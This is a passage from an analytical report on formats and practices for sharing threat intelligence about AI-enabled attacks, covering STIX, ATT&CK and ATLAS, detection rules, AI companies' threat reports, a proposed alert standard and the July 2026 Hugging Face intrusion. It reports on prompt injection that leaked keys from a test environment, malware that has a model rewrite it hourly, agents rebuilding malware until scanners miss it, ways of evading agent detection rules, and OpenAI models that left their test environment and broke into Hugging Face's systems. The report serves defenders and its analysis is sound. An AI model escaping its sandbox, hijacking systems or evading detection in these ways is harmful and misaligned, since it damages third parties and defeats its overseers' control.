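A companion protocol, TAXII, carries the objects between organisations. A TAXII server holds collections of STIX objects, and subscribers' software regularly checks for new ones. Subscribers can also add objects if the server's owner allows it. An author can also share STIX objects without TAXII by putting them in one file, called a bundle, and emailing it.

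### What STIX has no place for

STIX has no object for language models. One author might enter Qwen as a tool, since the LAMEHUG malware used it and a tool can have a name and version. Another might describe Hugging Face's service as infrastructure, and a third might mention the model only in the free-text description of LAMEHUG. All three would be valid STIX, but a program searching for every attack that used Qwen would probably miss two of them.

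STIX has no specific field for the prompts either. An author could attach them as a file or copy them into a note, but a recipient's software would not recognize them as prompts. This matters for LAMEHUG because its prompts were fixed text that defenders could search for. Splunk's *Analytics Story* suggests looking for encoded prompts in traffic to Hugging Face, which few office computers normally contact.

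STIX also lacks a field for how much the model decided in an attack. Its field for sophistication describes the person or group responsible. Whoever writes the alert would have to explain in prose that LAMEHUG's model only wrote commands, or that AI agents carried out 80–90% of GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. Software could not sort attacks by their degree of automation, even if everyone agreed how to measure it.

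The graph does have one advantage over a simple form with a box for "model used" when attackers combine models, because an author could link each model to the steps it performed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an attack on the Mexican government that used both Claude Code and GPT-4.1.

STIX could describe a control incident without naming an attacker, because it has a separate object for incidents. In version 2.1, however, this object is a placeholder that holds little beyond a name and a description.

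### Adding to STIX without changing it

Anyone can fill these gaps by writing an extension. The author publishes an "extension definition", an object containing an identifier, a version number and a link to a schema, which is a file that specifies the new fields and their allowed values. An extension can add fields to an existing object or create a new type of object. For example, the threat-intelligence site dogesec published one that adds an object for weaknesses, so that authors can record the CWE types that CVE records use. An AI company could add fields for the model name, version and prompt to the malware object.

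OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025), a draft from the committee that maintains the standard, describes how an extension can gain official support. Whoever writes an extension may keep it private, publish it independently or offer it to the committee's public repository. The committee can then advise people to use it, or make it a candidate for a future version of STIX. The repository already has an extension that adds detail to the incident object.

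The extension mechanism protects existing software because recipients may ignore any extension they don't support. But this also means that if an AI company records the exact model in an extension, most recipients' software could skip that field. The policy also lets the committee consider several extensions for the same concept at once, so two companies could publish valid but incompatible ways of naming a model.

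Even major users are slow to adopt STIX's newer mechanism for adding fields. MITRE publishes its catalogue of attack techniques in STIX but adds its own fields by an older method that the standard now discourages, and it hopes to switch "one day".

### Catalogues of techniques

That catalogue, ATT&CK, gives each known attack technique a name and number so that different authors can refer to the same thing. For example, T1566 is phishing, and T1566.001 is phishing with a malicious attachment. ATT&CK groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals, such as gaining access or stealing data. It also has entries for attacker groups and the software they use, each listing the associated techniques.

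MITRE's entry for LAMEHUG lists 25 techniques and sub-techniques, from phishing to sending stolen files over the attackers' own channel. None is specific to AI. MITRE filed the request to Qwen under T1102.002, "Web Service: Bidirectional Communication", which covers malware that exchanges messages with its operators through a legitimate website. This describes the network traffic reasonably well, but it groups LAMEHUG with malware that doesn't use AI. The model's name appears only in the explanatory text.

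The entry gives some support to CISA's view that AI changes the speed and scale of attacks rather than their methods. But Hugging Face could not learn from the technique numbers which model the malware called or what it asked, and the numbers don't record the order or pace of the attack. MITRE created the entry in April 2026, nine months after CERT-UA's notice, which was too late for an urgent alert.

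MITRE has a second catalogue, ATLAS, which follows the same design and covers attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection. In autumn 2025, MITRE worked with the security firm Zenity to add techniques aimed at agents, such as poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and using its tools to send data out. MITRE added more agent techniques in 2026. An alert about the fake invoice that hijacks an accounts agent could therefore cite one ATLAS number for the hidden instructions and another for the misuse of the agent's tools.

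*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) compared several catalogues and gave ATLAS a "No" for its coverage of multiple agents and their tools. That seems harsh given the additions made to ATLAS weeks earlier, and Cisco's own framework got a "Yes" in every row. Still, Cisco's framework is more detailed in places, with 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques that also cover harmful content and supply chains.

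The main drawback of Cisco's framework is that it adds another set of identifiers. Direct prompt injection is AITech-1.1 in Cisco's framework and AML.T0051.000 in ATLAS, and the security group OWASP has its own list. Somebody has to maintain a table of equivalents, or software will treat two alerts about the same technique as unrelated when they use different identifiers.

ATT&CK and ATLAS both describe what adversaries do, which makes them awkward for control incidents. ATT&CK has a technique that fits an engineer's agent finding and using a colleague's stored password, but citing it could lead readers to think somebody had attacked the company. An author can still use the technique's number to describe the action, provided the alert states clearly that nobody directed it.

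### The Pyramid of Pain

The security analyst David Bianco proposed the Pyramid of Pain in 2013 to explain why some indicators are more useful than others. It ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change once defenders start looking for them, with the hardest at the top.

| Level | In the LAMEHUG case | What the attacker must do to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Emailing a disguised program that gathers documents and sends them out | Plan a different kind of attack |
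| Tools | LAMEHUG itself | Write or obtain another program |
| Network and host artefacts | Stolen files collected in C:\ProgramData\info\ | Edit the program |
| Domain names | Address of a server that received the files | Register or hijack another |
| IP addresses | The same server's numerical address | Move to another server |
| File hashes | Hash of the attached program | Alter a single byte |

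Agents weaken the lower levels because they can make such changes themselves, repeatedly and with little effort. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google documented in 2025, which contained a prompt telling Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's source code every hour. Each rewrite would change the file's hash, so a hash shared with defenders would stop matching the current version within about an hour.

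Malware that rewrites itself is decades old, so PROMPTFLUX extends an existing problem. An attacker can now get the same effect from a prompt, without knowing how to write such a program. File hashes were already losing value because intruders increasingly use software installed on the victim's machine instead of malware. Mittelsteadt and colleagues quote figures from the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that 79% of the attacks it detected in 2025 involved no malware.

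Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their methods as well, which would weaken the upper levels too. An agent that fails to steal a password might try to exploit a software flaw, then a misconfigured account. They propose looking for "invariant behaviors", the steps an attacker cannot avoid without giving up the goal. For example, an attacker stealing documents has to read them and send them somewhere, whatever commands it uses.

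So far this is mostly a forecast. The wording of LAMEHUG's commands could vary from one machine to the next, but the program put its stolen files in the same folder every time. Attackers reuse things out of haste or habit, and the FBI evidently still thought IP addresses worth publishing in its ARTEX notice. Old indicators also help an organisation check whether somebody broke in last month, because the attacker can no longer change what the logs recorded.

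### Sharing the search itself

Some defenders share a rule that their monitoring tools can run, instead of a list of traces. Snort rules match network traffic, YARA rules match patterns inside files, and Sigma rules search logs. The STIX committee considered Snort and YARA before deciding that no existing language met its needs and writing its own. A STIX pattern can describe a sequence of events:

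```
([domain-name:value = 'huggingface.co'] FOLLOWEDBY
 [process:command_line LIKE '%systeminfo%']) WITHIN 300 SECONDS
```

This pattern would flag a computer that contacted Hugging Face and, within five minutes, ran a command listing system details. It would still work if the attacker changed the file hash or the server receiving the stolen documents, but the attacker could defeat it by hosting the model elsewhere. It would also flag some innocent programmers. Support for such patterns varies, because software can meet the lowest of the standard's three conformance levels without supporting them.

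Rules in these languages mostly examine files, logs and network traffic, but an attack on an agent may be visible only in the text the agent reads and the tool calls it makes. Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is an open format for rules that examine this text and these calls. Each rule specifies a pattern, the input to examine and test cases that show the rule works. When Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* described the project in June 2026, it had more than 400 rules, with titles such as "Agent Memory Manipulation" and "Human Approval Fatigue Exploitation". A plugin for the agent toolkit ADK checks the user's message, the full request to the model and every tool call, and stops the agent if a rule matches.

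The recall of ATR's rules, meaning the share of attacks in a test set that they catch, varies widely between test sets. They caught 98.0% of one collection of jailbreaks found in real use, 66.0% of the prompts in a set called hackaprompt, and none of those in PromptBench or PromptInject. ATR matches fixed patterns of text, so an attacker can get past it by rephrasing an instruction. Some of the low scores are less serious than they look because of what the test set contains. For example, recall was 1.3% on AdvBench, which consists largely of plain requests for harmful content, with no attack on an agent for a rule to recognise.

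The project's claim to cover all ten categories in OWASP's list of agent risks should also be read cautiously, because a category can count as covered even when most attacks in it go undetected. ATR publishes its poor results and recommends other safeguards alongside the rules, including isolating the agent and having people review risky actions. Its Python engine, pyATR, cannot detect sequences or analyse conversations over several turns, so an attacker could evade it by splitting an instruction across three harmless-looking messages.

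Microsoft, Cisco, Gen Digital and the threat-sharing project MISP have added ATR rules to their tools, according to ATR's list of adopters, where organisations report their own use. The format's maintainer, Adam Lin, was working alone in Taiwan and funding the project from his savings while he looked for grants and one or two co-maintainers. Large companies' products may therefore depend on a maintainer who could run out of money.

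### From a US government project to OASIS

STIX has had steadier support. MITRE developed it with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In 2015 DHS handed STIX and TAXII to OASIS, the standards body that later took over CSAF's predecessor. OASIS's *STIX Version 1.2.1. Part 12* still carries a US government copyright notice for 2012 to 2016. OASIS released a draft, *STIX™ Version 2.1* (2019), for public review in July 2019 and approved the standard in June 2021.

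The US government kept a role after the handover. In 2025, one of the committee's two chairs worked for DHS and the other for CIRCL, Luxembourg's response centre. The editors included staff from MITRE and IBM. The committee drafted only small changes that year, such as adding the programming language Rust to a list of suggested values. At this pace, fields for AI agents would probably reach users years sooner through an extension than through a new version of the standard.

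### How much organisations share

A good format doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service, since 2016 under a 2015 law. Members exchange indicators and defensive measures in machine-readable form, and the service now uses TAXII 2.1. The DHS Office of Inspector General has reviewed it repeatedly, most recently in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

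| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume depends heavily on a few contributors. It fell sharply in 2022 after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity platform joined in March and soon accounted for 89% of the collection open to all members. The inspector general partly blamed CISA's inadequate outreach for the lack of participants.

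It is harder to know whether the shared indicators helped anyone. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, all private organisations. Those interviewed found the service useful, but members who value it are probably more likely to reply. An earlier review, DHS OIG (2022), found that the quality of the information had improved only to a limited extent while participation grew.

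The legal basis is also uncertain. The law protects companies from liability when they share threat information, and without it many would have to consult their lawyers first. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that a stopgap measure kept these protections in force only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035. CISA told the inspector general in 2025 that it had no immediate plan to close AIS even if the law lapsed, though its officials expected members to share less.

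Commercial services have a different weakness. Each covers only a small part of what attackers do. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors' indicators for 22 groups that both claimed to track, and found an average overlap of only 2.5% to 4.0%. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, about 60% of the signals shared by the Global Signal Exchange, which pools reports of online fraud, were new to the organisations receiving them. Low overlap is a good reason to pool information, but it may also mean that many entries are noise, which a company subscribing to a single feed cannot easily check.

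## AI companies' threat reports and a 2026 proposal to standardise them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish threat reports, based on their records of what attackers asked their models to do. The reports don't follow a common format, and in May 2026 Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed one.

The companies also tend to cover different subjects. Most of the cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are scams or covert influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who runs them. Google writes more about hacking and has a second source of evidence. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on findings from Gemini, Google's own model, and from Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for victims. Anthropic covers both hacking and influence operations, along with surveillance, fraud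 and weapons.

### The GTG-1002 report

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, government and critical infrastructure. It labelled the group GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its internal term for people it observes abusing AI. On 13 November, it described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It reported that AI agents did 80–90% of the work, and assessed with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

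Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. It also added classifiers to catch similar misuse. Since the affected organisations were warned privately, the public report was mainly useful to others.

Those other readers got an early description of a method. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that by the following September it had found this method among every class of attacker it investigated. Attackers no longer had to build the software themselves, because freely available frameworks such as PentAGI, one of the five in CISA's November alert, reproduce much of it. A security team that read the 2025 report therefore had several months to prepare. But Anthropic published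 no IP addresses, domain names or file hashes with that report, so the team couldn't check whether GTG-1002 had already been in its network.

### Four reports compared

The table compares the GTG-1002 report with three from 2026. The first is OpenAI's 30 September notice, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about people who tried to extract its models' private reasoning, which could help them train their own model. The second is the February edition of Google's AI Threat Tracker, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues examined. The third is Anthropic's 10 September report, the company's most detailed account of misuse according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

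| | GTG-1002 (November 2025) | Distillation campaign (September 2026) | AI Threat Tracker (February 2026) | Anthropic's misuse report (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI involved | Claude Code, with no model version | OpenAI's own models, as the target | Gemini, with no version | The Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families |
| Tools and techniques | How the attackers ran Claude as a largely autonomous operator | Manipulating conversations so that a model repeated reasoning it should keep private | Scattered through the narrative | Names of malware and tools, with several attacks described stage by stage |
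| Indicators of compromise | None | No break-in; the activity took place in conversations with the models | Available to registered users | Given for several groups, including attackers' IP addresses |
| Basis for attribution | High confidence, without the evidence for it | A separate section on OpenAI's assessment | Google's own tracking of state-backed groups | Varies by case; for one group, language, methods, targets and a match with public reporting |
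| Time to publication | 6 to 10 weeks after detection | 12 to 13 weeks after the earliest activity | 6 to 19 weeks after the activity | Up to about nine months after Anthropic stopped the activity |

The figures in the last row are not comparable because each company gave a different starting point. Readers need to know when a company detected an attack to tell how long it held the warning. Ukraine's CERT-UA took a week to publish its notice on LAMEHUG, but it had one piece of malware to explain, while Anthropic had about thirty targets to investigate.

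Google's indicators were also less public than its report. iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state backed hackers* describes them as available to registered users, so a security officer who read only the public page would have had no indicators to check against her logs.

A company can explain an attribution without publishing anyone's conversations, as OpenAI did for a phishing case in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It said the activity overlapped with that of two groups security firms already tracked, UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388. At least one ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. OpenAI also said the users wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry. An analyst at another firm could check the email address against her own records, but would probably give the language less weight, since many people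 write Chinese and an attacker can fake it.

### Four complaints about current reports

Mittelsteadt and colleagues make four general complaints about these reports, and three of them cite the GTG-1002 report as an example.

They first complain that companies describe attacks inconsistently. They found that OpenAI had listed attackers' techniques systematically in one report, while Google had included them loosely in its February narrative. Few reports gave specific indicators. A defender comparing two attacks may therefore have to reread both accounts and extract the techniques herself.

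The reports also give little detail about models and methods. They name products such as "Claude Code" and "Gemini", but the models behind those products change. Without the model version, other researchers can't easily test how that model behaves in an attack or look for patterns specific to it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also say that reports leave out the frameworks attackers build around a model and the tricks they use to get past its safeguards. GTG-1002 is a partial exception, since Anthropic did describe how the attackers operated.

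A company that discloses everything about its own model may still have seen only part of an operation. In 2025, OpenAI described a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026), it warned that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The publisher of an alert may therefore have to say which stages it could not see.

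A third complaint is that many claims are vague or lack evidence. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not substantiate its attribution of GTG-1002 to China or explain how it measured the 80–90%. The figure may also leave out the human effort spent developing the attack methods, which could have been substantial. If so, the campaign needed more skilled labour than the percentage suggests and would have been harder for other groups to copy.

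Finally, Mittelsteadt and colleagues find the reporting selective and slow. OpenAI published reports every few months, and the GTG-1002 report came out long after the campaign was active. Companies sometimes warned unspecified "partners" first, at their own discretion, so other organisations were not warned in time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give two reasons why delay is especially harmful with agents. An attacker banned by one AI company can switch to another company's model if the second company doesn't know about the attack. Attackers may also change their methods soon after a report appears, so its details are most useful in the first days.

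Agents can also finish an attack long before a quarterly report is due. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* summarises a case from Google's September report in which attackers using agents took less than six hours to compromise a cloud resource and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials. A prompt public report could not have stopped that theft, but it might have helped the next target.

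### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report was better on attribution and indicators. For example, Anthropic explained why it thought a group it calls GTG-20006 was Russian. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz". The group's methods and targets fitted Russian espionage, and the activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that other researchers already tracked. Anthropic also named the group's malware and listed more than a dozen kinds of target and technique. Readers still can't inspect the underlying logs, but they can compare these details with their own evidence.

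The report also explains why attacks have become harder to attribute. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded state group. Anthropic now considers this unreliable because AI gives lone criminals abilities that once required a skilled team. A company that names a government therefore needs to offer other evidence, such as the attackers' infrastructure or an operator's identity.

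Anthropic's treatment of automation changed less. It now tries to assess "uplift", meaning how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an attack. This is more informative than a single percentage because an agent may make an attack much faster without making it any more sophisticated. But Anthropic still makes some vague claims. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in this theft, which is no easier to check than the figure of 80–90%.

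Some of the missing details would have been risky to publish. Anthropic reported that GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, had used Claude to find several unknown vulnerabilities in "a major security product", but its account did not name the product. Customers would want to know whether they use it, but naming it before the maker had a fix could have helped other attackers find the same flaws.

The report was more detailed, but it did not come out faster. Anthropic had published its previous threat report, on GTG-1002, ten months earlier. Microsoft had already made part of the GTG-20006 case public in July, when it described how attackers tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware to guests, which it called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic referred readers to Microsoft's account, which helps them connect the two names.

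In another case in the report, a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment that made it reveal the keys it used to reach several companies' models. A follow-on campaign from the same infrastructure then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, using one successful method with small changes each time. A one-page alert on the first day, describing the planted instructions and advising companies to remove production keys from test environments, could have protected some of the companies attacked later. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and partners where appropriate, but the public account came later.

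OpenAI, by contrast, moved towards shorter and more frequent notices. In June 2026 it published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, about two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. In August it published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, which has separate headings for the actor, AI activity, other activity and impact. The distillation notice appeared on 30 September and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on 8 October. The August and October influence notices use similar headings, so readers can find the same kind of fact in the same place.

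OpenAI's notices also show that alerts about influence operations need different fields from alerts about break-ins. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that, in the October case, Russian operatives had set up a fake research centre and recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for. A newspaper editor needs the centre's name and examples of its material, and would have no use for file hashes.

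Companies' own labels for attackers can become shared references if outsiders adopt them. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and attackers, indexes Anthropic's reports by GTG number. Its entry for the September 2026 report lists 37 groups but omits GTG-20006, one of the report's main cases. A machine-readable list from Anthropic would have made this omission less likely.

### The proposed standard

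Mittelsteadt and colleagues call their proposal the Agent Security Alert Standard. It has three goals:

- **Public warning.** Defenders everywhere should learn of a threat in time to respond, whether or not they belong to a sharing group.
- **Action.** An alert should contain enough detail for defenders to detect the attack and for AI companies or others to disrupt it.
- **Assessment.** Alerts should show policymakers and defenders what attackers can do with agents and how this changes.

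These goals require different information on different schedules. A hospital needs a description of the attack today, but does not immediately need to know how much of it was automated. Policymakers need a careful estimate of the automation and can wait a month for it. The proposal does not divide its requirements into an early alert and a later full report, although doing so would ease the conflict.

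The proposal's governance rules cover definitions, distribution and timing. All publishers would use the same definitions of terms such as "AI agent" and "degree of attack automation". They would issue each alert in one version for people and another for software, because agents attack too quickly for defenders to rely on copying details by hand. They would also send alerts directly to affected organisations and to anyone able to disrupt the attack, instead of waiting for them to find a web page.

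Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest adapting coordinated disclosure to decide when alerts should be published. An attacker's agent might read an alert and change tactics, so a detail that helps defenders could lose its value soon after publication. The proposal doesn't set a deadline or define which events are serious enough to require an alert, so a company could follow every rule in it and still publish two months late or not at all.

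The content rules begin with the items NIST already lists for ordinary alerts, such as affected platforms, impact, severity and mitigations. Publishers would add:

- the models used, including the exact checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model from a particular point in its training;
- how the attackers got past the models' safeguards;
- the framework that coordinated the attack, and whether it ran several agents together;
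- any agents belonging to other people that the attackers hijacked;
- the degree of automation;
- indicators, with the most durable ones first.

The GTG-1002 report would have needed several additions to comply, including the model checkpoint and a definition of its 80–90% figure. Anthropic could have supplied both fairly easily, since it runs the model and made the estimate. It might have been more reluctant to explain exactly how the attackers got past Claude's safeguards, because others could try the same approach on Claude or another company's model.

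### Which evidence should come first

The proposal ranks indicators by how difficult they would be for a capable agent to change, following the logic of the Pyramid of Pain.

| Evidence | Priority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Highest | They are the most costly to change, security teams already have a shared vocabulary for them, and some steps are unavoidable |
| Tool use | High | Only some tools suit a given task, and an agent inside a victim's network may have few to choose from |
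| Indicators of behaviour | Include, though still experimental | Changing them means changing the logic of the attack, but researchers have not settled how to define or share them |
| Indicators of compromise | Low | Agents can change them quickly and many attacks leave few, though they still add context and speed up repairs |

Indicators of behaviour are patterns across several actions that might each look harmless alone. For example, an account might log in at an ordinary hour, open every shared folder in alphabetical order and start compressing files within a minute. An office worker could do any of these things, but is unlikely to do all of them so quickly.

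The GTG-20006 case supports the low rank for indicators of compromise. The group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt it until none did. The group then moved the new version to a disposable server for use in live attacks. Anthropic concluded that attackers working this way could, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders could write and install them.

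But the same report gives a good reason not to rank these indicators too low. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates ran an operation that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys left in their code. AI gave him more capacity to attack but evidently didn't make him careful. He exposed the address of his server, several access tokens for his Telegram bots and a proxy with its login details written into the program, all of which defenders could have used immediately.

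The high rank for tool use is the least certain. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research suggesting that an agent's network traffic and pattern of tool calls can reveal which tools it uses. But that research concerned privacy risks to people who use agents, so it doesn't establish that the patterns would survive an attacker's attempts to disguise them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also make two stronger arguments. Some tools need a lot of computing power or must be learned during the attack, which limits how freely the agent can switch. And if a tool runs as a central service, an alert naming it lets the operator cut the attacker off.

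Defenders may identify a tool and still know little about who is using it. Anyone can download PentAGI, and professional testers may run it with their client's permission. A rule that detects PentAGI would show a bank that somebody was testing its defences, but the bank would then have to find out whether it had authorised the test.

### Who would maintain it

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want an AI industry consortium to write the first version of the standard and update it often. They prefer the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the Model Context Protocol and has many member organisations. Their second choice is the Frontier Model Forum, though they note that its membership is small and entirely American. Later, a more widely trusted body such as NIST or FIRST could develop the standard further and formalise it for international use.

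The proposal places this second stage only "in the medium run" and doesn't specify what should trigger it. The industry owners of the advisory format that became CSAF kept it for five years before passing it to OASIS. If the same happened here, the companies that publish most alerts would decide for several years what an alert had to reveal about their own products.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, an industry-run body through which AI companies, cloud providers and others would share signs of malicious agents worldwide and coordinate action against them. They model it on the Global Signal Exchange for online fraud.

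### What the proposal leaves out

The proposed standard is designed for cases where attackers use agents. It offers little when the agent is the victim, apart from requiring alerts to mention hijacked agents. After the GTG-50020 attack on the vendor's test environment, for example, other companies with similar environments would need to know what text the system read, which keys it held and whether it could send them out. An alert might include these facts under "affected platforms" or "mitigations", but the content rules don't specifically mention them.

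Control incidents fit even less well. For Anthropic's visa applications, the degree of automation would be close to 100%, which would not help readers. The required content also does not include the model's instructions or the limits set for it.

A voluntary standard also lets companies decide what to publish. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it found, not typical misuse. That selection is sensible for readers who want to learn about new methods, but it makes the reports a poor basis for estimating how common such attacks are. A common format would make the published cases easier to compare, but not more representative. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that industry has sometimes resisted formal schemes for sharing security information, and that companies might adopt the standard unevenly or ignore it.

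Even a company willing to publish alerts may misidentify an attacker. One French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys to AI services, mixing his requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners. The provider's records would at first have linked his requests to those customers. If an attacker runs an open model privately, the victim or an investigator has to write the alert.

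Google has an advantage here because Mandiant investigates break-ins whichever model the attacker used. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's tracker covers misuse of Gemini and of tools from outside Google. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one framework exploited already patched flaws with no human input. A standard written mainly for AI companies would also need to suit investigators, who may know exactly what an agent did to a server but not which model checkpoint it used. It would need to let them enter "unknown" for the checkpoint without making the alert invalid.

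Mittelsteadt and colleagues concede that basic concepts are still unsettled, so the standard would need frequent updates. If an update in March changes the definition of "degree of attack automation", readers cannot compare February's figures with April's unless each alert records which version of the definition its publisher used.

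## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the notices that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was dealing with a control incident, but Hugging Face at first knew only that an unknown attacker's agent had broken in. Between 16 July and 26 August, the two companies, a software supplier and outside investigators published at least seven documents about the intrusion, which did not follow a common format.

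### An agent without an owner

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut network access. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, whereas Anthropic took weeks to disclose GTG-1002.

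Hugging Face wrote that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack, reached some internal datasets and taken credentials (the keys and tokens that give access to services). The company did not know which model was involved, and wrongly suggested that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed or an open model without restrictions.

Hugging Face told customers that day to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It also disclosed that the attack had entered through its processing of uploaded datasets, something many other AI platforms also do. Its most unusual advice was that other defenders should have a downloadable model ready to run on their own machines before they need one. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests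 because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

Hugging Face said its analysis had extracted indicators of compromise, but it published none of them, so a security team could not use the disclosure to check whether the same agents had been in its own network. The disclosure also did not suggest that AI companies should look at their own tests. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case on 20 July as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an agent.

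### How the two companies made the connection

OpenAI read the disclosure and, on 17 July, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.) On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research environment, but at first nobody there linked it to Hugging Face.

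The link to OpenAI emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face therefore did not learn whose models were involved until nine days after the intrusion began, a week after it ended.

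### OpenAI's statement of 21 July

The next day, OpenAI (2026) publicly identified the source as a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full abilities. OpenAI said it was sharing preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened" and to show what models could now do. It promised more detail on the vulnerabilities once its investigation was complete.

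The most useful news for most defenders was that no criminal group was using this agent to attack one AI platform after another. Companies that test models also learned that a test environment they considered isolated might not be. But OpenAI said the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, which it described only as a proxy and cache for software packages, so a company running such a program could not tell whether it had the same one. OpenAI had reported the flaw to the software's maker and was working on a patch, so leaving out the name followed normal practice for coordinated disclosure.

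The security vendor Secure Blink pointed out in *Hugging Face did not know at the time of its own disclosure* that neither company had published a CVE identifier, a severity score, the name of the exploited software or any indicators. It matched the attack to ATT&CK techniques itself and labelled the result a hypothesis. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* drew mostly familiar lessons from the two notices, such as isolating whatever executes code and using short-lived credentials.

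Others objected to the tone. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He had a point, since OpenAI also used the statement to invite defenders to apply for access to its cyber models. But it contained the one fact that only OpenAI could have supplied, and OpenAI published it within a day of making the connection.

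On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a technical report would follow the company's review with outside advisers, but gave no date. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### A separate advisory for the flawed software

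The software was JFrog's Artifactory, which stores and supplies software packages. JFrog published *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's statement. Willison (2026) noted the following day that the release notes for the repaired version listed eight CVE identifiers credited to OpenAI.

JFrog's notice was the most practical of them all, because an administrator could quickly tell from it whether to act that night. According to ToolsLib (2026), JFrog told customers which version to install and warned that attackers could combine the flaws into a critical attack if the owner had switched on anonymous access, which is off by default. JFrog had already protected its cloud customers.

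She could not learn which of the eight flaws the agents had used. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* reported that neither company would confirm whether the published flaws were the ones exploited, and asked why OpenAI spoke of one flaw and JFrog of several. OpenAI partly answered on 28 July, when it named Artifactory and said its models had found further flaws during the review. Its August report describes agents exploiting more than one. But in its account of events, the report gives a CVE identifier for only one Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-66384. That flaw was part of an attack on OpenAI's own test systems that did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion.

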